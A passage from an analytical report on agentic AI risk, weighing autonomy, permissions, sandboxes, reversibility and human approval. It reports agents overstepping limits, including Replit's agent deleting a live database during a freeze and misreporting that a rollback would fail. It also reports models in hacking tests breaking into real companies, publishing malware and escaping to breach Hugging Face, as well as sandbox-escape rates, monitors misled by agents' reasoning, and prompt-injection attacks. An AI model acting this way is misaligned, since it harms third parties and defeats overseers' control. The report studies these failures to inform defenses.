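| VA contracts | None to remove | It could already only flag | Yes, with whole contracts and clear criteria | Yes, and the VA says it had review |
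| NEH grants | Almost none to remove | No, officials made the decisions | Probably not, the criterion itself was unlawful | Yes, but only in court |
| MiDAS | No model | Yes, if it could flag but not decide | Yes, with weekly wages | Yes, with proper notice |
| Robodebt | No model | Yes, if it couldn't demand money | Yes, with actual fortnightly income | Yes, if reviewers could reject the average |

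Less freedom would have helped only with the triage bots. A bot that can only choose one label from a list can't run a command or publish a credential, whatever instructions an issue contains. This supports the view that risk rises as the model controls more steps. But limiting a bot to labels removes its tools as well as its freedom to choose steps.

An AI system's freedom to choose its next step does not always predict its risk. Daelman describes workflows that insert the model's answer directly into a command, so a stranger might steal credentials even if the model chose no steps. Khan advised Cline to let its agent only read files and use a few necessary GitHub commands, which would have left the agent free to choose its own steps but with no general way to run an attacker's program.

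A bot with few tools can still have broad permissions. Google's bot needed only a few commands to leak its credentials, and Cline's bot could reach the release job through the cache. Developers have to consider everything a run can reach, including stored files, passwords and the software that displays the output.

Restricting who can write the input would have stopped the attacks on Copilot and the triage bots, but could also have made these tools less useful. By default, the GitHub versions of Claude Code and Codex run only when someone with permission to change the repository triggers them. Cline had switched off this protection, probably because a triage bot is of little use if it ignores strangers. The default also doesn't cover everything the agent may read. Daelman found that Claude could pick up hostile text with its own tools even when nobody had put it in the prompt. For Copilot,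 Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping text from outside the company separate from internal documents, but accept that the assistant might then miss useful information. Willison (2025), in a post on Ravia's report, considers EchoLeak another case of the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and an outgoing channel.

Better input for the benefit systems would have been records of when people earned their money. After the US Department of Labor disallowed averaging, Michigan reversed fraud findings based on averaged earnings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. This put the burden of a missing record on the state instead of the accused person.

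Human review would have helped in some cases, but only at the right point. Cline already required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but the stolen credential let someone publish directly to npm without it. With the NEH grants, people were involved throughout and made the unlawful decisions themselves. A Robodebt reviewer who had to accept the averaged income would have confirmed the same false debts.

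An appeal works only if people learn about the accusation in time and someone corrects the rule as well as the individual case. A state audit of MiDAS found that appeals upheld fraud in only 8% of cases (Open Minds, *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so appeal results may overstate the error rate, but they were still a clear sign that something was wrong. Another audit found that in 2014 the agency hadn't given people proper notice of the accusations, so many couldn't appeal before the deadline. In August 2015, Michigan stopped letting the system decide fraud cases automatically and gave those decisions to trained staff.

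## Harms from autonomous agents, with and without containment

An agent can cause harm by choosing an action that nobody wanted, even without an attacker or a bad rule. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It did so during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing, and despite instructions not to go ahead without approval. It then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version wouldn't work, but he recovered the data by hand.

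The agent chose to run the commands, but they did damage only because it had access to live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development, where programmers try things out, had deleted data from production, the version that real users depend on. Replit then began automatically separating the two databases. With that separation, the same decision would have destroyed only test data. Limiting the agent to a fixed sequence of steps that didn't include deletion would also have saved the database, but a coding tool that can't decide what to do next would be much less useful.

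When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked after its queries returned no results. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible account of its own actions whether or not the account is true.

### Tests that reached real companies

The best-documented cases from 2026 come from tests of how well models can hack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a piece of data on a practice network and the model tries to break in and find it. To measure everything a model can do, developers often run these tests without the filters that stop customers from using it for attacks.

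Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident. Between them, the four involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work:

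- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of production data and deleted some records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
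- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The testers gave these models a goal, tools and, without realizing it, an internet connection, but no passwords to any of the companies' systems. The models obtained the rest of their access themselves, so a list of their initial permissions would have greatly understated what they could reach. This complicates the view that risk lies in a model's tools rather than its freedom, because an internet connection is a broad permission for a model that can break into other systems.

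The models' choices also mattered. Anthropic restarted the models from various points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorized the attack. Mythos 5 kept attacking as the evidence that the internet was real became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped by itself in the original run, but it continued in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck.

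In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, but in September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. These conclusions are compatible, since a closed connection would have kept the models' bad behavior inside the exercise. Anthropic is assessing its own products, though it has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

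In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. According to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026), it created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub. Internet access made the harm possible, but most runs had no such effect. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

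The models in all these exercises were instructed to attack something, so the results provide little evidence of how often an office assistant would do the same. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. It also found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

### What a sandbox limits

The invented coding agent, with its isolated copy of the company's code, shows what each kind of sandbox limit does and doesn't cover.

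| What the sandbox limits | What this prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Reading or deleting anything outside the copy | Bad changes inside the copy |
| Network | Sending data out or attacking other systems | Misuse of any connection the task needs |
| Credentials | Acting under an employee's identity | Misuse of any account the task needs |
| Computing time | Running up a large bill | Wasting everything up to the limit |

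The more useful an agent has to be, the more outside access its developers need to give it. An agent that fixes bugs may have to install other people's software, and one that answers customers needs to read their messages. NVIDIA warns that even a service the agent has permission to use can move data or start other computers beyond the developers' control.

A sandbox also can't control what people do with the agent's output. Suppose the coding agent fixes the reported bug but accidentally weakens the program's password check. The harm begins outside the sandbox, when a developer accepts the change and releases it to customers.

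The company can reduce this risk by testing the change and reading it carefully. If it accepts hundreds of changes a day with little review, the sandbox still protects the company's passwords and its other files, but gives customers much less protection.

### Limits outside the agent

Apparently nothing in the software enforced either Replit's freeze or Anthropic's statement about internet access. NVIDIA argued in August 2026 that such measures, which it calls behavioral controls, can't guarantee security. Behavioral controls include prompts, the model's safety training and the orchestration code, and they influence what an agent tries to do. Infrastructure controls, such as network rules and account restrictions, determine what it can do, regardless of how the model justifies its request.

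Developers design orchestration code to be easy to modify, which makes it a poor place for a rule that nobody should be able to change. Rules written there also tend to rely on assumptions about model behavior that go out of date as models improve. NVIDIA adds that a control "that the agent can decline to invoke" isn't effective. Limits should therefore be in place before the agent starts, and subagents should run under limits they can't exceed. Warning signs such as unusual activity may reduce an agent's access but should never increase it.

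In Replit's case, an infrastructure control could have blocked all database deletions from the agent's account. The agent could have made the same decision and received an error message.

NVIDIA develops OpenShell, a product that enforces limits of this kind, so it has an interest in the argument. But it accepts that infrastructure controls can fail because someone writes the wrong policy. Anthropic and its testing partner made this kind of mistake when they believed the exercise was offline. With the limits outside the agent, safety no longer depends on the model following them, but it still depends on people setting them correctly and checking them.

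NVIDIA's advice also takes some account of the model. Its strictest security profile covers red-team tests, runs with the most advanced models, and runs without the usual safeguards. By default, agents in this profile should have no outside communication. NVIDIA evidently thinks the isolation an agent needs depends on more than its list of tools.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open, while OpenAI's models got out of an environment meant to keep them off the open internet.

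On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organizations, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its production systems. The company didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI (2026) was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, after reducing their tendency to refuse such tasks. The models left the test environment, entered Hugging Face's systems and took the benchmark's solutions from a production database. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the unreleased model was mainly responsible. OpenAI found no sign of a wider aim and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark. This fits the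 earlier worry that a system can pursue a narrow goal by routes its designers never considered.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The agents took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to later findings summarized in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026). They reached five customer datasets and some stores of source code. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses, and no unauthorized software change reached users.

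The breach also created a lot of work for both companies, although neither company's statement includes a financial estimate. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside investigators and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for programs. OpenAI accepted slower research in exchange for stricter controls and shut down the unreleased model. Underhill (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own research systems were also breached. OpenAI also found that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

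Replit's agent already had the access it needed to delete the database, whereas OpenAI's models started with very little access and acquired more during the run. The test would probably have seemed fairly safe to anyone who considered only the access OpenAI had granted.

### Can sandboxes hold as models improve?

Whether a sandbox contains a model depends on how often the model tries to escape and whether it can. Anthropic's recent models seem to try less often but are also more capable.

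Anthropic measured how often models take an available way out of a sandbox by putting them in a deliberately weakened one and counting the scenarios in which they used files or credentials from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports rates of 39% for Claude Mythos 5, 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest of the three. Because the sandbox was weak on purpose, these rates don't show how often a model could break through a well-built one.

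Even a low rate matters when an agent runs many times. If scenarios are independent and each has a 3.1% chance of such a case, the probability of at least one in 100 scenarios is 1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. For Mythos 5, it would be about 63% after two scenarios. These rates wouldn't apply to a sandbox without such a weakness, but a company may not know whether its sandbox has one.

Anthropic found a similar improvement when it simulated the exercise in which Mythos 5 had published the malicious package. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these results because the newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true.

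Models have become better at finding flaws in software, including those that a sandbox might contain. Pogorelec reports that when Anthropic tested models on 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. A Mozilla engineer quoted in the same article found that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches for flaws in the Firefox browser. These tests didn't measure whether models could escape from sandboxes. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first.

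Real sandboxes have a mixed record. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of recent internal tests found no model breaking the boundary where the company had used its own sandbox software. But an outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the case low in severity. A clean record is also weaker evidence about the next model if that model is much more capable than the ones reviewed.

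Developers can add monitoring in case the sandbox fails. During tests, Anthropic now uses a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and suspicious. When it detects an escape attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its live monitors reliably catch the behavior seen in the incidents. However, another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

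A monitor can therefore run outside the agent and still be misled by what the agent writes. One lesson in OpenAI's technical report is that controls should be independent of one another. Suppose a sandbox fails in one out of 100 dangerous runs and a monitor misses one out of ten. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail in only one dangerous run out of 1,000. If the same skill that gets a model out of the sandbox also helps it mislead the monitor, both could fail in as many as one out of 100.

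### Control flow and permissions together

The table sorts these incidents and the earlier pipeline cases by how freely the model chose its steps and how much the system could access. OpenAI's models appear twice because their access changed during the run.

| | Narrow permissions | Wide permissions |
|---|---|---|
| **Low control-flow autonomy** | Reviews of VA contracts; reviews of NEH grants | Invoice pipeline (invented); Microsoft 365 Copilot; MiDAS; Robodebt |
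| **High control-flow autonomy** | Coding agent on an isolated machine (invented); OpenAI's models inside the test environment | Replit's agent; Google's and Cline's triage bots; Claude models in tests with internet access; OpenAI's models after they got out |

Some of these placements are debatable, because the triage bots had a fixed trigger, and MiDAS and Robodebt contained no language model. The number of cases in each cell does not measure how common harm is.

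Systems with wide permissions could do damage directly, whether or not a model chose the steps. With narrow permissions, the harm was less direct. Officials acted on the answers about contracts and grants, and OpenAI's models had to leave their environment before they could harm anyone outside the company.

The model's freedom matters most in that last case. The invoice pipeline can't gain access to anything new by itself, but a free-running agent can search for a way out and use whatever it finds. An agent's level of freedom can therefore add new risks as well as multiply the risk from the tools it starts with, because a capable model that chooses its own steps may be able to acquire more tools.

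A sandboxed agent is less risky than a pipeline with dangerous tools only while the sandbox holds, which depends partly on the model's ability. With a model that is poor at hacking, the company's coding agent is probably much safer than its invoice pipeline. If the company switched to a far more capable model, the agent's rung and formal permissions would stay the same, but the company would need to retest the sandbox before relying on it.

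## Can the action be undone, and does a person check it?

A company that isn't sure its sandbox will contain the system can also limit harm by making sure the system's actions can be undone, or by requiring a person to approve risky steps first. Neither safeguard depends on who picks the steps, so either might predict harm better than the ladder.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) combines the two in a scheme for public bodies and other regulated organizations. One axis is autonomy, for which it adapts Feng and colleagues' five user roles, from operator (L1) to observer (L5). The other is agency, which it defines as what the system can perceive and affect.

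| Agency level | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1: model only | Reason and write about material it receives | Summarizes text that a person pastes in |
| L2: internal | Use safe local tools, such as sandboxed code | Flags missing fields in a draft form |
| L3: read-only | Search outside sources without changing them | Writes a memo on relevant case law |
| L4: reversible writes | Change outside records when undoing the change costs little | Creates a pending note that a caseworker can amend |
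| L5: committed writes | Change outside records when undoing the change is costly | Submits a final filing or makes a payment |

The top two levels differ only in how hard a write is to undo. Safin and Balta treat that difficulty as a property of the action, regardless of who authorizes it. A manager's signature doesn't make a payment easier to recall, and an unsupervised agent's draft is still easy to delete. Reversibility therefore belongs on the agency axis and approval on the autonomy axis.

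They describe four example configurations:

- **Baseline** (low agency, low autonomy): a person supplies a document and copies the model's summary into another system by hand.
- **Supertool** (high agency, low autonomy): the system updates records or sends formal notices, but a person triggers each step.
- **Autonomous monitor** (read-only agency, high autonomy): the system scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard.
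- **Transformative agent** (high agency, high autonomy): the system handles a whole procurement process and writes to official records, and nobody signs off on individual actions.

Safin and Balta think the supertool and the monitor are workable even under strict rules, and that the transformative agent is the hardest to deploy. They reason that people have fewer chances to correct errors as autonomy rises, so the system should have only the powers that the model can handle alone. This is an argument about design that they haven't tested against records of harm.

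The invoice pipeline is in the same corner as the transformative agent because it makes payments (L5 agency) and fits the observer role (L5 autonomy). The coding agent has only L2 agency and L4 autonomy, so the pipeline ranks as riskier under this scheme, but not under the ladder.

Reversibility predicts the size of a harm better than its likelihood. Users could easily reverse Cline's unauthorized release, which limited the damage but didn't make the attack less likely.

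### Making mistakes cheaper

Safin and Balta suggest six tactics for moving a system around this space, and three would suit the invoice pipeline. Tool fencing restricts what a tool accepts. The payment tool could reject any account number missing from the supplier records, regardless of the model's output. Write staging puts a draft between the system and the official record, which turns an L5 action into an L4 one until someone confirms it. The pipeline could prepare payments in a queue. A checkpoint is a fixed pause at which a person approves, corrects or rejects the work.

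In one example, a public body receives a stream of PDFs, emails and receipts. An agent decides which unit should handle each item, summarizes it and emails it there. The developers set up the document system so that the agent couldn't make changes unrelated to this job. They considered having an expert confirm every item, but left this step out of the live version once the classifier that sorts the items was accurate enough. Now only items with a low confidence score go to an expert, so an item misclassified with a high confidence score is sent out unchecked.

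The developers rated the emails as reversible because staff who receive a misdirected item can correct the mistake, so they didn't use write staging. That is reasonable for a receipt but less convincing for medical records, which the wrong office may have read before anyone corrects the mistake.

### Why undoing is harder than it looks

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. An edit to a private file with a saved copy can meet all three. A bank transfer fails the second condition if only the bank can reverse it, and fails the third once the money arrives.

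Actions that fail these conditions aren't all equally bad, so Waghmare and Sufi use five classes:

- **R0:** no outside effect.
- **R1:** fully restorable.
- **R2:** compensable, meaning that a further action leads to an acceptable result at a limited, known cost.
- **R3:** hard to recover, for example because it takes a person or an outside process.
- **R4:** irreversible.

A deleted database can be in a recoverable class if a good backup exists. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) reports that Replit's spokesperson credited the product's checkpoints with reversing its agent's deletion, although Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data by hand. A disclosed secret is always R4 because the company can replace a leaked password but can't undo a stranger's having seen a customer list.

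Read-only agents can also leak data through web requests, so they are less safe than their L3 rating suggests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found 29 successful attacks that they could link to a particular action. Requiring approval only before writes would have paused 18 of them. Also requiring approval for web requests made after the agent had read any data would have paused all 29.

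An action also becomes harder to undo over time, because other people build on the changed version. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the agent's saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. A merge that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits were on the same line, it left the decision to a person.

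Deciding whether an action is reversible takes judgment. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft a classification of 536 tools by how hard their actions are to undo, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, also with AI help. Only 75 of the 148 ratings in this review matched the draft, and 67 put the tool in a harder-to-undo class. Sufi was the only reviewer and saw suggested answers, so the result doesn't measure how far independent raters would agree, but it resembles the AutoGen raters' inconsistent scoring of what agents can do.

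### Systems with an undo function

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early system, lets a model act first and has a person check the result afterwards. For example, it can copy an email before deleting it so that it can restore it later. For actions it can't undo, it limits the damage by restricting access, for example by letting the model read email but not send any. One of its examples of an undo is deleting a sent Slack message, which doesn't help if someone has already read it.

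In August 2025, the data-security company Rubrik introduced a product that tracks agents' actions and can roll them back, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Rubrik Hits 'Undo' on AI Agent Mistakes* (2025). In research, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works and describes undoing outside effects, such as payments, as even rarer.

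*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that being able to undo actions helps. Its agents repair faults in cloud services. Code sets the order in which the agents run, but the models choose the repair commands. If a repair makes the service worse, as measured by alerts, broken service guarantees and lost capacity, the system reverses the commands one by one and tries something else. It blocks destructive commands or makes them reversible, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

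With GPT-4o, now an old model, this system solved nine of 13 problems. It solved two when it had only one attempt, and three when it could retry but not undo. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but undoing plausibly helped because each failed repair otherwise left the service harder to fix.

Undoing an agent's work means restoring the outside world as well as the agent's memory. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that developers can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but may not be able to reverse its effects on the world. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores both the context and the files in the agent's workspace. With this system, the agent completed more long engineering tasks than when it carried on from its mistakes or started again. However, the system can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, and the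 agent decides when to go back, so an error it doesn't notice remains.

When an action can't be undone, software can delay it. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, give the example of a travel agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. Their system makes the bookings immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the email until the whole trip is settled. They tested it on 500 emails that should never have gone out, for example because an earlier step had failed:

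| Method | Unwanted emails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
| Act, then compensate for mistakes | 400 of 500 |
| Return to a checkpoint and replay | 200 of 500 |
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 of 500 |

Atomix still delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. The last row shows how much depends on someone classifying each action correctly.

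Software can also refuse any action it has no way to undo, but that makes an agent less useful. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each action from 0 to 1 by how well the agent could reverse it, gives a sequence the score of its least reversible step, and blocks anything below 0.80. The paper tests this rule with six models on airline, retail and telecom customer service. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and service, and the stronger models often did worse. Task scores measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so they show the rule's drawbacks better than its benefits.

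### Small changes add up

A weakest-step score also doesn't account for repetition. Suppose an agent makes 100 hotel bookings by mistake and each costs $30 to cancel. The sequence gets the same score as a single booking, but undoing it costs $3,000. Chen and colleagues limit this problem by allowing at most 20 commands before the system must either accept the result or undo it.

Retries are a common source of repeated actions. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated faults in which an action succeeds but the confirmation is lost. The agent sees an error and may try again, which can charge a customer twice. Two small models completed 83.5% of tasks when no fault occurred. On the tasks they could otherwise do, they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. Simply retrying caused a duplicate effect in 53.3% of trials.

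A unique key for each request can prevent a retry from repeating an action if the receiving service uses the key to recognize repeats. For subscription renewals, such keys raised the recovery rate from 40% to 100%. The model's freedom had little effect because a fixed rule triggered the retries. The invoice pipeline could also pay a bill twice this way.

### A checkpoint can go on any rung

Developers can add a checkpoint to a fixed pipeline, a router or a free-running agent. In the invoice pipeline, they would put it between extraction and payment. In an agent, the orchestration code can pause whenever the model calls the payment tool. Both systems then have the same protection against an unapproved payment, even though they are at opposite ends of the ladder.

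Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints from escalation, in which the agent decides when to ask for help. Escalation interrupts people less often, but it depends on the agent recognizing its own limits. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the earlier version, which suggests that people shouldn't rely only on a model to determine what they can undo.

An agent's freedom to choose its next step may still affect how well people review its actions. A clerk at the invoice checkpoint sees the same three facts every time, while a developer supervising a coding agent may see dozens of unfamiliar commands in an afternoon.

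### Do people catch harmful actions?

By default, Claude Code used to ask users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and warns of "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% and adds that 25% of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

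Most commands are probably safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before it started work, which suggests that people engage more with one readable plan than with a long series of separate commands. This figure doesn't measure how well users spot danger, because they may have wanted a different approach.

A controlled experiment gives more direct evidence of how well people check an agent's actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

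The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with a live database. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The exact rates may differ in other workplaces, but the gap is large, and the decline during a session is consistent with fatigue.

A human check that catches 13.6% of commands reduces the expected loss by only 13.6%, if the commands caught are typical of the rest. In the earlier invented example, capping payments at $100 reduced the expected loss by 99%.

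Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may choose the two modes for different kinds of work, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

The classifier makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

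Auto mode decides what needs checking partly by whether an action can be undone. Claude can edit files inside the project without review, since version control keeps the earlier versions. Riskier actions go to the classifier. A company could similarly ask people to review a few actions that are hard to undo instead of every command.

### Speed and the time to notice

If people can reverse a system's effects, its freedom to choose steps matters less. The cloud-repair agents could try risky fixes because a failed attempt left no lasting change. The same freedom would be dangerous in a system that handles payments or private data.

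The opposing argument is that a fast agent can do a lot before anyone notices. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four sessions at once and checking in only when needed. If each of four sessions made one change a minute and the engineer looked every two hours, the engineer could have 480 changes to examine each time. A single command can also affect many things. In a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

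But speed isn't specific to agents. MiDAS and Robodebt each repeated the same mistake thousands of times by following fixed rules. Such errors are probably easier to find once someone understands the rule, whereas an agent may make a different mistake in each file.

In both kinds of system, someone has to notice a mistake while they can still undo it. If the company held each invoice payment for 24 hours, a clerk who checked the queue every morning could stop a fraudulent payment, but a clerk who checked only on Fridays would usually be too late.

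## Do autonomy and risk rise together in real use?

Incident reports leave out the systems that run without trouble, so they can't show how often people give an AI system both a lot of freedom and the power to do serious damage. Usage data can help, and the largest source of direct evidence is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of 998,481 tool calls from systems that other companies and developers had built on the Claude models.

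For each call, Claude read the context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and scored the action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Risk ranged from 1, if a mistake would have no consequences, to 10, if it could cause substantial harm. Autonomy was low if the agent appeared to be following a person's explicit instructions and high if it was working independently. The researchers then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the scores in each.

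| Cluster | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that computer systems are running properly | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Building hidden backdoors that steal access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

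The system checks scored much higher on autonomy than the chemical handling, but much lower on risk. The backdoors scored high on both, though Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. Few clusters combined high autonomy with high risk. Most risk scores were low, while autonomy scores varied widely.

The study plots all the clusters but doesn't report a correlation between the two scores. The ten clusters it names have a correlation of about −0.47, but this is weak evidence about the rest. Five were chosen for their high risk and five for their high autonomy, and choosing clusters that way tends to produce a negative correlation even when the two scores are unrelated.

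### What the two scores measure

Anthropic uses "autonomy" informally to mean independence from human direction and oversight, so its autonomy score doesn't measure who controls the program's flow. An agent that monitors a computer system may run on a timer and do the same few things every time, which would put it near the bottom of a ladder that ranks agents by that control. It probably scored 8.0 because no person was telling it what to do.

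The sample also leaves out many fixed pipelines, because it includes only actions that a model takes through tools. The invoice pipeline wouldn't appear, since a script calls the bank and the model only returns three values. The study therefore compares agents with other agents and can't show whether agents are riskier than workflows.

The risk score is also limited because it mainly reflects how bad a mistake would be, not how likely one is. Suppose a company let a model choose the steps in a payment system, and this doubled the chance of a wrong payment. Each wrong payment would cost as much as before, so the risk score might not change. If autonomy multiplies the risk from tools, as NVIDIA's account suggests, these scores might not show the effect at all.

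Claude also gave both scores, using general judgment instead of fixed criteria for each number. If it tends to rate actions as riskier just because they are unsupervised, that tendency alone would make the two scores rise together. Some scores are also debatable. For example, cryptocurrency trades got only 2.2 for risk, although they can lose real money and are hard to reverse. The researchers couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and privacy rules kept them from checking the underlying data.

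Averages can also hide a pattern inside a cluster. Some agents that retrieve medical records may wait for a doctor's request, while others search the records unprompted. The second kind could be more dangerous, but both count toward the same averages of 3.2 and 4.4.

### How much supervision agents get

Anthropic found that 80% of the tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper bound because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes labeled a call as involving a person when none was involved, while its labels of no involvement were nearly always correct.

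The low share of irreversible actions is less reassuring about whole tasks than about individual calls. If a coding agent edits files 99 times and then emails a customer, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, but every such task includes an action it can't undo. Agents that make many calls also count for more in the sample than agents that make one large payment.

People supervised complex work less. They were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This fits the earlier argument that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

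In Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, people changed how they supervised as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase in interruptions.

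The reasons for interrupting suggest that most of these users weren't preventing damage. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). A correction might sometimes prevent harm, but the study didn't measure how often.

A person's involvement may not mean that the person makes the decision. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts each did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, which the researchers randomly assigned to favor a particular option. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. A classifier for human involvement would probably have detected it in every session.

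### Freedom where little can go wrong

If people give agents freedom mainly where mistakes do little harm, those agents will look safe even if freedom makes mistakes more likely. There is good evidence that developers do this. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that were running or piloting agents and surveyed the developers of 86 such systems. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

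Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed used structured workflows, in which people had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. One system that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, and then identifies risks, although the agent works through each task by itself. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and only in a sandbox with strict automated checks on the results.

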